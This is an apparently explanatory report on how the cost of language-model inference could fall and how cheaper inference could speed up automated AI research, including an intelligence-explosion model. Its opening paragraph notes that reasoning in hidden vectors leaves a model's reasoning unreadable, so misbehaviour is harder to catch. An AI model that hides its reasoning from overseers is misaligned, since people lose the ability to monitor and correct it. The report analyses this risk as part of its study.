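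A more radical idea is to have the model reason in hidden vectors instead of written tokens. A token from a vocabulary of 130,000 carries at most 17 bits, while the vector from which the model chooses it holds thousands of numbers. Some researchers feed that vector back in as the next input without choosing a token. Each step still takes a full pass through the model, so the method saves money only if it needs fewer steps. Training is also slower, because the computer can process a written trace in parallel but must produce hidden vectors one after another. Nobody can read the reasoning either, so mistakes and misbehaviour are harder to catch.

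### Effort settings and measured savings

Many models now let the user choose how much work the model puts into a task. Sonnet 5 has five effort levels, and on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, it took about six times as many turns at the highest level as at the lowest. Opus 4.6 already reasoned more on problems it judged to be harder, as *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* describes.

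More effort can also make the result worse. The testing firm Vals.ai found that Claude Opus 5's top effort levels tended to produce more complicated code with more errors, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work on the command line, "high" beat "max" because attempts at "max" took longer, which left time for fewer attempts.

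Some comparisons hold the score constant. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that Opus 4.5 at medium effort matched the score of the smaller Sonnet 4.5 with 76 percent fewer output tokens. Each Opus token cost 1.67 times as much, so the output cost about 60 percent less. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives a larger example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27 percent in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million to reach that score in December. The number of tokens fell 8.6-fold, but the cost fell only about threefold.

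In both cases, a more expensive model did more with each token. Part of the reduction in tokens therefore came from paying more for each one, so an estimate can't multiply it by the saving from a smaller model as if the two were independent. Using a more expensive model to save tokens can also raise the total cost. On an earlier version of the Intelligence Index, Opus 4.5 used 48 million tokens and cost $1,498 to run, while GPT-5.1 used 81 million and cost $859.

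### Sending easy work to cheaper models

A router sends each request to a model that it predicts will be good enough. In a cascade, a cheap model tries first, a checker judges the result, and a stronger model takes over if the result is too poor:

expected cost = cheap attempt + check + share rejected × strong attempt

If the cheap model's attempt costs 20 percent as much as the strong model's, the check costs 5 percent, and the strong model redoes the 40 percent of results that the checker rejects, the total is 65 percent of the cost of using the strong model alone. This saving is useful only if the checker detects failures. A checker that approved everything would raise the saving from 35 to 75 percent, but it would leave the user with all the cheap model's mistakes.

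Routing is already common practice. GitHub's automatic selection handled more than 9 billion requests in June 2026, according to IT Brief UK. In September GitHub previewed HydraFusion, which adds cascades and reviews by a second model. TecnoAndroid's *GitHub Copilot sceglie da solo l’IA migliore con HydraFusion* gives GitHub's own offline results on three coding benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Estimated saving | Change in quality |
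| --- | --- | --- |
| TerminalBench 2.1 | 67% | +4.9 points |
| DeepSWE | 36% | −1.5 points |
| CheckpointBench | 65% | 0.1-point difference |

The finished product, Copilot Fusion, came within two points of Claude Code with Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis' coding index, at half the cost per task. It also used about half the tokens, according to The Free Press Journal's *GitHub Launches Copilot Fusion, Claims To Offer Cheaper AI Coding*. The average price per token must therefore have been about the same, so the saving came from using fewer tokens. Opus 5.5 was running at maximum effort, the setting where waste is most likely.

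### What Claude Opus 5.5 saves

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* reports that typical work costs about 40 percent less than with Opus 5, while input and output prices fell 20 percent. If every price had fallen 20 percent, a 40 percent lower cost would mean the work used 25 percent fewer tokens (0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75).

But the price of cache reads, which reuse context the model has already processed, fell 60 percent. If cache reads made up a share x of the old bill, the price cuts alone reduce the bill to 0.8 − 0.4x of its former size. At x = 0.5 that is 0.6, which accounts for the whole 40 percent reduction with no saving in tokens. Digital Trends' *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1 level performance* notes that cache reads make up most of the cost of agents and coding.

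The 100-turn agent shows how large the effect can be. These are its bills with identical token counts, using the cache-write prices of $6.25 and $5 per million that Franzen (2026) gives in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*:

| | Tokens | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cache reads | 5.84 million | $2.92 | $1.17 |
| New text, written to the cache | 110,000 | $0.69 | $0.55 |
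| Output | 10,000 | $0.25 | $0.20 |
| Total | | $3.86 | $1.92 |

The bill halves although the agent does exactly the same work.

Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 uses fewer tokens per task, and early testers agree. In one test relayed by Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Opus 5 needed 2.5 times as many tokens as Opus 5.5 to audit and fix a code base of 200,000 lines. That result covers only one task and comes from launch coverage. Anthropic also lowered the default effort from high to medium, which Digital Matters considers the main reason for the rest of the 40 percent in *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

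At maximum effort, Opus 5.5 used about 119,000 tokens per task on the Intelligence Index, compared with 73,000 for Opus 5, and cost more. At its medium setting, Opus 5.5 scored as high as Opus 5 had at maximum effort, and the work cost almost 80 percent less. With prices down 20 to 60 percent, token use must have fallen by roughly half to three quarters. This is strong evidence of progress at a fixed score, but the baseline is favorable, because Opus 5 at a lower setting might have come close to the same score for much less.

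### Whether the cost of a new capability persists

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that AI progress increasingly depends on spending more per task. Using a chart by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, he takes the longest tasks that a model completes half the time and divides the model's cost by the hours a person would need. Models of the time cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour at their most economical task lengths, compared with $120 for a software engineer. They cost far more near their limits. GPT-5's cost rose from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3's reached $350.

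Models that could do longer tasks also tended to cost more per hour. Ord concedes that the sample is small, that some of OpenAI's prices were estimates, and that the analysis doesn't plot hourly cost against release date.

Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mostly by letting models make use of longer outputs, and that matching a 100-fold increase in inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Training is a one-time expense that a developer can spread over all users, but every user has to pay again for long outputs. Epoch AI accepts much of this, including that hard new tasks are expensive at first. It objects that the 10,000-fold figure rests on slopes read from a few points on charts without numbers on the horizontal axis. It mainly replies that the cost of a given capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, so a task that costs $50,000 at first might cost $500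 two years later.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that a longer task takes more tokens, just as it takes a person more hours. Costs become a problem only when they rise as a share of what a person would charge for the same task. According to the essay, most progress in 2025 probably didn't raise that share, but its charts use invented data.

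Ord and Epoch AI can both be right, because Ord measures the price of a capability when it is new and Epoch AI measures it later. Only the later price matters for how much further the cost can fall. Epoch AI's rate also includes gains from faster chips, and Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models are brittle and do better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

Very long tasks are the hardest case for optimists about falling costs. *Agent economics*, a forum essay, builds on Ord's idea that an agent's chance of success halves with each additional stretch of work of a given length, and concludes that the cost per success grows exponentially with task length. If h is that half-life, w the human hourly wage and c the agent's cost per hour of human work, the agent is cheaper for tasks shorter than h × log₂ (w / c). With a half-life of 2 hours, a wage of $120 and an agent cost of $1, the limit is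 about 14 hours. Making the agent ten times cheaper raises the limit only to about 20 hours, while doubling the half-life raises it to about 28. An agent that can test its work along the way and restart from the last good point avoids much of this growth in cost, because it doesn't have to redo the whole task after a failure.

### Where the savings mislead

Average scores can hide losses on hard problems. Suppose a test has 90 easy questions and 10 hard ones, and a model with long reasoning solves 98 percent of the easy ones and 60 percent of the hard ones. If shorter reasoning halves its score on the hard questions, its average falls only from 94.2 to 91.2 percent. GitHub's results fit this pattern, since routing saved the least and lost the most quality on DeepSWE's long tasks.

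The cost formula can hide the same loss. If a model solves one task 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, its average success rate of 50 percent implies two attempts per solution. It actually needs an average of 1.1 attempts for the first task and 10 for the second, or 5.6 across the two. If shorter reasoning makes the model unable to solve the second task at all, retrying will not help.

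Lowering the effort setting also reduces quality on open-ended work, which has no single right answer. On AA-Briefcase, a test of professional documents and analyses, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Opus 5 a rating of 1720 at maximum effort and 1606 at high effort. If the ratings work as they do in chess, judges would prefer the maximum-effort work about two times in three. Buyers should therefore compare settings separately for easy and hard tasks.

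### Why no firm floor is known

METR (2026) defines expenditure at a fixed score as the least an agent has to spend to reach that score, which is finite only if the agent can reach it. A tester could find this minimum for one model by lowering the budget until the score drops, but a better model may need less.

For some tasks, the length of the answer limits how few tokens a model can use. Redwood Research points out that a software project needs at least a concise version of its code, whereas a mathematics problem with a numerical answer could in principle take a single token. The more reasoning a model can do in one forward pass, the closer it can get to that minimum. Epoch AI says the amount of reasoning that fits in one pass seems to be growing exponentially, though perhaps partly because models are larger. An agent also has to read files and wait for tools, however little it writes.

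No source gives a figure for how much further using fewer tokens can cut the cost of a task. Shorter reasoning, fewer turns and better routing could together reduce the cost of a solved task by an estimated factor of 1.3 to 4, most likely about 2, compared with the cheapest 2026 setting that still does the task. For tasks whose output is mostly text or code the user wants to keep, a factor of 1.1 to 1.5 is more plausible.

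## Combining the savings into one estimate

Multiplying the factors from the preceding sections would overstate the total saving, because two methods can reduce the same part of the cost, and removing one limit on speed exposes another. A forecaster therefore has to apply the savings to the cost model one after another.

### The procedure

1. Fix the workload: the context length, the speed per user, the ratio of input to output, and the tasks on which capability must stay the same.
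2. List what leading systems already do, and build it into the starting point.
3. Change one quantity at a time and let the batch size adjust. Erdil does this by searching all ways of dividing a model among chips for the cheapest one at each speed.
4. After each change, compare the times for memory, arithmetic and the network. The next saving counts only if it shortens the longest of them or makes room for more requests in the same step.
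5. Test capability on the finished system, with every change in place, and count the tokens it uses.

For the reference machine with a full memory, steps 3 and 4 need two formulas:

requests = (1,500 GB − weights) / cache per request

tokens per second = requests × tokens per step / max (memory time, arithmetic time)

### Four savings at 100,000 tokens

Suppose a developer stores the reference model's weights in 2 bits, halves its parameters by making each expert half as wide, and shrinks the cache to a quarter of its size. The three reductions multiply to a factor of 16. A drafter that yields 3.36 tokens per step would bring the product to 54.

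| Change, added to those above | Weights | Cache per request | Requests | Throughput |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference case | 500 GB | 7 GB | 142 | 1 |
| 2-bit weights | 250 GB | 7 GB | 178 | 1.25× |
| Half the parameters | 125 GB | 7 GB | 196 | 1.4× |
| A quarter of the cache | 125 GB | 1.75 GB | 785 | 5.5× |
| 3.36 tokens per step | 125 GB | 1.75 GB | 785 | about 18× |

The actual gain is 5.5-fold without drafting and about 18-fold with it. The smaller cache contributes its full factor of four because four times as many requests fit in the same space. Halving the weights gains much less because they fill only a third of the memory at the start, and the second halving frees only 125 GB, compared with 250 GB for the first. The gain from each method also depends on the order in which they are applied. Switching to 2-bit weights gives a 1.25-fold gain if done first, but only 1.1-fold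 after the other two changes.

The last row still overstates the saving, because it leaves out the drafter's computation and the arithmetic for attention. The 785 requests have 79 million tokens in their caches. Attending to them takes 17.5 milliseconds per position, and the arithmetic for the weights adds 0.7 milliseconds. Checking five positions therefore takes 91 milliseconds, almost four times as long as reading the memory, and total throughput drops to 4.8 times the reference case. Drafting a single token would work better, raising throughput to 6.4 times the reference case.

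### The same savings in short chats

At 2,000 tokens of context, the first two changes again raise throughput by factors of 1.25 and 1.4. The smaller cache then makes room for 39,000 requests, but the machine can't compute that many tokens in the time it takes to read its memory. Each token needs 32 billion FLOP for the halved weights and 16 billion for attention. At 36 PFLOP/s, the machine can process 750,000 tokens a second, 2.5 times as many as in the reference case.

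About 2,500 requests are enough to reach the arithmetic limit, so most of the space that the smaller cache frees is of no use. The operator would also switch drafting off at that limit. The four methods together therefore give a 6.4-fold gain at long context and a 2.5-fold gain in short chats, although their separate factors multiply to 54.

### Whether the losses add up

These calculations assume that the model keeps its abilities. In practice each method weakens them somewhat, and two methods used together can do more damage than the sum of what each does alone.

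Harma, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Interplay between Sparsity and Quantization*, compared the effect of combining quantization and pruning with the sum of their separate effects. Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 5.12. Rounding it to a 6-bit format added 0.12, and removing two of every four weights added 4.18, so adding both increases would give a perplexity of 9.42. The model with both changes reached 10.68, 13 percent higher. With 8-bit formats and the same pruning pattern, perplexity was less than 1 percent above the sum. Most of the other combinations also came close to the sum, and a few were slightly below it.

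The order of rounding and pruning matters more. If rounding turns weights of 0.26 and 0.34 into the same number, a program that prunes afterwards can't identify the smaller one. In *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models*, Nema, Kadiyala and Krishnamurthy (2026) tested models with 2.7 to 7 billion parameters. All 16 configurations collapsed when they were rounded to 4 bits and then pruned, while perplexity stayed around 20 when pruning came first. The procedure is a likelier cause of the collapse than the lack of information in the remaining weights that Nema and colleagues propose, because pruning first leaves no more bits and still works. The pruning also brought no speed-up on ordinary software, which stores and multiplies the zeros like any other number.

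Losses are more predictable when a model trains in its compressed format from the start. Panferov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations*, trained models of 30 to 200 million parameters with different combinations of sparse weights, rounded weights and rounded activations. Each change preserves a share of the model's effective parameters, and they found that multiplying these shares predicts the combined effect, though less accurately at 2 bits. If one change preserves 80 percent and another 70 percent, the model keeps 56 percent and needs 1.8 times as many parameters to compensate.

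Mild savings can be combined with almost no loss of accuracy. *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning* (2026) describes a method that skips half of the neurons in the feed-forward networks. Also rounding the weights to 8 bits changed one model's average score on five reasoning benchmarks from 54.0 to 54.3, and another's from 34.5 to 38.4. Rounding is unlikely to have improved the second model's reasoning, so its gain of about four points is probably noise, and a real loss of that size could go unnoticed.

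Models distilled at very low precision lose much more performance on long answers than on short ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, distilled four small models at 2.79 and 1.88 bits per weight from full-precision teachers. With ordinary distillation on fixed text, the models kept 82 percent of their performance on short questions but only 35 percent on the mathematics problems in MATH-500, which need longer answers. One of the models ran out of tokens on 95 percent of these problems, compared with 27 percent at full precision, mostly because it had started to repeat itself.

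Adding on-policy distillation raised the average on MATH-500 to 70 percent of the original performance, which is a large recovery but not enough to save money. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, solved 36.0 percent of the problems at 1.88 bits and 68.8 percent at full precision. It therefore needs about 1.9 times as many attempts per solution, while going from 4 to 2 bits saves only a factor of 1.25 in the reference case. Even where accuracy holds up, speed improves less than memory use. *BitNet Distillation* (2025) reports 1.58-bit students with nearly ten times less memory and largely unchanged accuracy on the tested tasks, but at most twice the speed on ordinary processors.

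A forecaster can't apply one standard discount for the capability lost to compression. In *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) compressed twelve models with the same settings and measured the increase in loss on mathematics, code and question answering. The increases differed by up to a factor of 100, and the ability that declined most varied by model family. The researchers applied one compression method at a time, and the effects of combined methods are unlikely to be easier to predict.

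Speculative decoding doesn't reduce quality further, because the full model checks every token, but it can provide less of a speedup when the model is quantized. *Speculative Decoding Meets Quantization* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter model on an A100 chip with one request at a time. Checking a tree of 60 drafted tokens took less than 1.2 times as long as an ordinary decoding step with 16-bit or 8-bit weights, but 1.8 times as long with 4-bit weights. Smaller weights take less time to read from memory, which leaves the chip less idle time for checking drafts. The number of accepted tokens hardly changed. When a small model filtered the drafts first, a 4-bit model with 70 billion parameters ran 2.78 times as fast as without drafting, and 1.31 times as fast as with the tree alone.

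### A complete system

NVIDIA ran the most complete test of combined savings on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. In *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration*, Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the experts and limited 8 of the 18 full-attention layers to a window of 8,192 tokens. They then retrained the model with distillation and reinforcement learning to recover lost accuracy, and stored its cache in 8 bits. Average accuracy matched or slightly exceeded the original model's.

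On eight H100 chips, the new model produced 1.63 times as many tokens a second as the original at long context and 1.22 times as many at short context. The windows made the cache 40 percent smaller, which could by itself explain a factor of 1.67, so removing experts must have added almost nothing at long context. On a single H100, the new model was 2.82 times as fast at long context. The original often had room for only one request on that chip, and the smaller model had room for more.

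However, the gain per finished request on the eight chips was at most 1.29-fold. If both figures compare the models under the same conditions, the new model's answers were about a quarter longer. Bercovich and colleagues had already merged two trained versions to keep the answers short. Training only on problems that call for long reasoning had raised accuracy but also lengthened the answers.

### Low, central and high estimates

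The estimate should start from the best practice of 2026, which here means the reference model with a cache like DeepSeek-V4-Pro's and two drafted tokens per step. At 100,000 tokens of context, 2,000 requests fit in memory. In each step, reading memory takes 10.6 milliseconds and the arithmetic on the weights takes 10.7. At 2.44 tokens per request per step, the machine generates about 457,000 tokens a second, 75 times as many as in the plain reference case. This gain is part of the starting point, so it doesn't count as future progress. Like the earlier figures, it assumes rated speeds and ignores network traffic. It also leaves out attention, which takes little compute with a sparse cache.

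This machine is already close to its arithmetic limit. Running a model with 32 billion active parameters, it can't exceed 562,500 tokens a second, which is 1.23 times the present rate. If the amount of arithmetic per token stays the same, lower precision, a smaller cache and better drafting can therefore raise throughput by a factor of no more than 1.23 together. Multiplying their most likely separate factors of 1.1, 1.7 and 1.1 would give 2.1, which is above that limit.

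Shrinking the model, however, saves more here than in the reference case. The earlier factors of 1.2, 1.5 and 2.2 correspond to cutting the parameters by factors of about 1.3, 1.8 and 4. When arithmetic is the limit, the saving equals the cut in parameters, provided that the active parameters shrink in the same proportion. Greater sparsity and 4-bit arithmetic, which earlier helped only prefill, now speed up output too. Nobody has tested both in one large model, so the table never combines them. It counts a factor of 1.2 for sparsity in the central case and 1.8 for 4-bit arithmetic in the high case.

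| Remaining saving | Low | Central | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller model with equal skills | 1.3 | 1.8 | 4 |
| Cheaper arithmetic on the weights | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Lower precision, smaller cache and better drafts together | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.23 |
| Fewer tokens per task | 1.3 | 2 | 4 |
| Product | 1.7 | 4.8 | 35 |

The products in the outer columns are correct only if every guess is wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, taking the square root of the sum of their squared logarithms narrows the range to between 2.7 and 15. The savings in the first and last rows also conflict, because a smaller model tends to need more tokens. If its answers are a quarter longer, as those from NVIDIA's model seem to have been, all the results fall by about a fifth.

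For coding, mathematics and similar work at long context, a reasonable estimate is therefore that the cost can fall by another factor of about 4, with a range of 2 to 12. For work that depends on broad factual knowledge, the central estimate is a factor of between 2 and 3, because the model can't shrink nearly as much. No published study has measured any of these totals.

The estimate depends most on how far a model can shrink without losing skills and how many tokens it can save. Moving either assumption from its low to its high value changes the result threefold. The same change in the row for precision, cache and drafts alters it by less than a quarter.

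The estimate also depends on the mix of input and output. The agent with 100 turns reads about 100,000 new tokens and writes 10,000. If arithmetic is the limit in both prefill and decoding, prefill accounts for roughly 90 percent of the agent's cost. A design that skips half the layers in prefill, as V4.1-Flash does, could then raise the central estimate for this agent from 4 to between 6 and 7.

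### How long the savings would last

Gundlach and colleagues put algorithmic progress at about threefold a year, after removing the effects of competition and hardware. The number of years that the remaining savings would last at a constant rate is

years = ln (remaining factor) / ln (yearly factor)

| Remaining factor | At 3× a year | At 1.8× a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.6 years | 1.2 years |
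| 4 | 1.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 12 | 2.3 years | 4.2 years |

A stricter correction for hardware would give the slower rate. Even at that rate, the savings in the central estimate would be used up in under two and a half years. Either the cost of fixed capability will fall markedly more slowly before the end of the decade, or the list of savings is incomplete.

The list is probably incomplete because it contains only methods that someone has already described. For example, DeepSeek's cache shrank from 70 kB per token in 2024 to 0.89 kB in September 2026. A forecaster in 2024 who allowed for a fourfold reduction would have missed most of this drop. The table also leaves out better serving software, which could bring real machines closer to their rated speeds.

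*The Next 1000x Cost Saving of LLM*, a November 2025 blog post by an engineer, predicts a 4-fold gain from models and algorithms over three years for the applications of that time, and another 4-fold gain from the software around agents. To avoid double counting, it includes compilers and serving software in its figures for chips and systems instead. Together, the two software factors give a 16-fold gain, or about 2.5-fold a year. If the gains arrive steadily, about 7-fold remained in October 2026, which is within the range of 2 to 12 estimated above. This agreement is weak evidence because the post's figures are the writer's own judgement. They also start from DeepSeek-V3, so they include the switch to sparse attention, which the estimate above treats as already made.

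The post raises each software factor to 10 for the workloads expected in three years, which have longer contexts and more work in parallel. These higher factors compare the cost of running those workloads on present and future systems. Hardly anyone runs such workloads today, so the factors don't measure how much cheaper today's tasks will become.

### What better chips would add

Better chips would multiply these savings. If the cost of a given amount of computing keeps falling by 30 percent a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, it falls 2.9-fold in three years. *The Next 1000x Cost Saving of LLM* reaches a similar figure by a different method. It predicts savings of 2-fold from memory, 1.25-fold from chip manufacturing and design, and 2.5-fold from specialised systems, such as cheaper chips for prefill. These multiply to 6.25, but it also predicts that memory and chip area will cost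 1.5 to 2 times as much, which reduces the saving to between 3.1-fold and 4.2-fold. Multiplying the central software estimate of 4 by a threefold hardware saving would give a total of about 12.

Software also changes which hardware improvements matter. In the plain reference case, more memory bandwidth speeds up output at long context, but an operator who uses a small cache and drafted tokens also needs faster arithmetic.

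The physical minimum energy per token is too far below present use to help with a forecast. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, count 12 bits per token and get a minimum of 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per token. They estimate present use at 1.8 joules per token, about 5 × 10¹⁹ times as much.

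That ratio counts only the bits of the finished token and none of the computing needed to choose it. The reference model performs 64 billion operations per token. If each one erased 100 bits, the minimum would be about 2 × 10⁻⁸ joules, and the gap would shrink to a factor of 100 million. The estimate changes by a factor of several hundred billion depending on what is counted, so it can't be used to predict how much cheaper inference will become. Energy is also a small part of the cost. At the 7 cents per kilowatt-hour that Litowitz and colleagues give for American industry, 1.8 joules per token comes to 3.5 cents per million tokens, compared with $1.09 in the plain reference case.

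## From cheaper inference to more automated researchers

Developers increasingly use AI agents to do AI research, so cheaper inference could speed up the research that makes AI better. On a fixed stock of chips, the number of agents that can work at the same time is

copies at work = total tokens per second / tokens per second that one copy uses

In the reference case at 100,000 tokens of context, the machine generates 6,100 tokens a second, enough for 142 copies that each write 43 tokens a second without pause. Agents write fewer tokens a second on average because they also wait for their tools. The 100-turn agent from the section on the cache writes 10,000 tokens in about 730 seconds, or about 14 a second. If the operator moves each agent's cache out of memory while the agent waits, one machine can run about 440 such agents.

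With the best practice of 2026, which uses a small cache and two drafted tokens per step, the machine generates 75 times as much output but can run only six times as many agents, about 2,700. Arithmetic is now the limit, and this agent's prefill takes up about nine tenths of the machine's arithmetic capacity, leaving enough for about 50,000 output tokens a second. Each run is also shorter, at about 540 seconds, so an agent uses 18 tokens a second.

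Using fewer tokens per task can increase output without changing the number of copies. If each copy needs half as many tokens and turns per task, the same number of copies can finish twice as many tasks. Tasks finished per hour is therefore a better measure than the number of copies.

### A fleet of 30,000 agents

Anthropic reported that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Anthropic doesn't publish how large its models are or how many tokens the agents write. If the agents ran on the reference model and worked like the 100-turn agent, 11 reference machines running at rated speed would be enough. Real machines are several times slower and Anthropic's models are probably larger, so the actual number of machines must be much higher.

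Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month, which allows a rough check on the assumed 18 tokens a second. If each decision was one action by one of these agents, an agent acted about once every 80 seconds. At 18 tokens a second, it would write about 1,500 tokens per action, which is plausible for a model that reasons at length.

The second check is cost. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a research project in which nine agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, or $22 an hour per agent. At Claude Opus 5's list prices, the 100-turn agent would cost $19 to $26 an hour, depending on how fast it writes. The two figures may agree partly by luck, because some of the $18,000 may have paid for experiments rather than for running the agents.

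If the cost of inference fell fourfold, the central estimate from the previous section, the same chips could do the work of 120,000 such agents.

### Why ten times the copies is not ten times the research

Agents that work in parallel often try the same ideas. Economists model this duplication by assuming that the pace of progress is proportional to the amount of research raised to a power λ of at most 1. If λ is 0.5, ten times as many agents make progress only 3.2 times as fast. Making each agent faster should cause less duplication than adding agents, but in the reference case, doubling the speed nearly doubles the cost per token.

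Some tasks also still need people. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. According to Kwa, a researcher at METR, even infinitely fast coding could at most double a researcher's output if other work is a strict bottleneck and took up half of the researcher's time to begin with. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, so either the bottleneck isn't strict or much of the extra code adds little.

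Researchers also need chips for experiments. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, cite interviews in which AI researchers expected to progress 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. If ten times as many agents share the same chips for experiments, each has a tenth as much computing power. By that estimate, each would progress 40 percent more slowly, so together they would achieve six times as much as before, and less after allowing for duplicated work.

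A developer can also use the chips freed by cheaper inference to run more experiments. Suppose agents use 20 percent of the chips and experiments use the rest. If inference becomes four times cheaper, the same agents need only 5 percent, leaving 95 percent for experiments instead of 80. That allows only 19 percent more experiments, so the gain is small unless agents take up a large share of the chips to begin with.

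Several estimates combine these effects. The last column of the table assumes that the pace of progress rises with a fixed power of research labour:

| Estimate | Increase in research labour | Increase in the pace of progress | Implied gain from ten times the labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson and Houlden | 900× | 8× (2 to 32), software only | 2.0× (1.3 to 3.2) |
| Redwood Research | 5× | 2× | 2.7× |
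| Anthropic | about 40× | 2× | 1.5× |
| METR's report on Anthropic | 12×, by staff's own estimate | 1.9× | 1.8× |

The first three rows are judgements, not measurements. Davidson and Houlden's 900-fold increase means replacing each researcher with 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The second and third rows come from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which argues that Anthropic's figure greatly understates the effect of extra labour.

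The last row comes from METR's November 2026 investigation of Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Staff who used the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. The two numbers don't match exactly, because the score trend covers a whole year and METR attributes most, but not all, of the acceleration to AI.

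METR saw no sign that a shortage of chips for experiments would hold back progress in the next 12 months. But it isn't confident in that assessment, according to passages quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz. Outsiders can't check the assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Two conditions for an explosion

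Additional automated researchers could improve AI software, which would make automated researchers cheaper and more capable, and so on. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) works out when this loop would keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, an outcome called a software-driven intelligence explosion.

The model separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the amount of research that a unit of inference computing produces on those tasks. Technology, A, improves at the rate

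dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here R is the amount of research, λ accounts for duplicated effort, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and δ is a constant. Efficiency grows in proportion to A^η, and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ). Two limits apply to R:

R ≤ L + X

R ≤ L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

L is the number of human researchers. X is the labour the chips supply, measured in human researchers, and α is the share of tasks AI can do. The number σ measures how well extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. It lies between 0 and 1, and at 0 nothing can make up for a missing task.

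The first limit explains why Tadepalli compares efficiency to population growth. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and its chips do the work of another 5,000. Total research can't exceed the work of 6,000 people, no matter how many tasks AI can do. Automating more tasks divides the same 5,000 among more of them. With the number of chips fixed, only higher efficiency adds to the population of automated researchers.

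The second limit applies when copies are plentiful but can't do every task. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for σ, AI that can do 26 percent of the tasks raises total research at most 2.2-fold, even with unlimited copies. If AI can do 90 percent, the limit is about 370-fold. Anthropic says that Claude leads 26 percent of its AI research and development, but people still supervise that work, so the fully automated share is lower.

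An explosion requires both of these conditions:

efficiency returns = λ × η / β > 1

capability returns = λ × μ / ((1 − σ) × β) > 1

Each doubling of cumulative research must more than double both efficiency and the second limit. If either falls short, progress eventually slows down, however fast the other improves.

### The calibration

Efficiency returns equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows by 0.92 log points a year, or a factor of e^0.92 = 2.5. He gives half the weight in this estimate to the price data of Gundlach and colleagues, and the rest to three estimates of how fast the computing needed for training has fallen. Research input, measured by the number of staff at leading AI companies, grew by 0.86 log points a year. Efficiency returns are therefore 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07, with a 95 percent interval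 of 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability returns are harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates from the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining work that only humans can do. After removing the part of the trend that came from more training compute, Tadepalli estimates capability returns of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

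Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. In another 37 percent, only the capability condition held, so low efficiency returns alone prevented the explosion. Uncertainty about the growth of efficiency accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty in the result, while the other five inputs together account for 24 percent. The 49 percent is a share of draws from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and Tadepalli warns that it isn't the probability of an explosion.

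The central value of 1.07 is so close to 1 that reasonable changes to the data can reverse the result. With the stricter correction for hardware discussed in the section on past prices, the price data would show a fall of 1.8-fold a year, and the efficiency returns would drop to about 0.73. Tadepalli's alternative measure of research input, which includes chips for experiments and grows by 1.15 log points a year, would lower the returns to 0.80. On the other hand, Tadepalli's definition of efficiency includes better work on tasks that AI can already do, as well as lower cost at fixed capability, so efficiency in this broader sense may grow faster than the price data suggest.

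### What a ceiling would change

The model assumes that η never changes, so efficiency can grow forever. Suppose instead that efficiency can rise only by a further factor of H. If the supply of chips is fixed, research then can't exceed L + H × X, where X is held at its present value. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress eventually slows even if AI can do nearly every task. In this model, a ceiling on efficiency therefore rules out a lasting explosion but allows a temporary acceleration.

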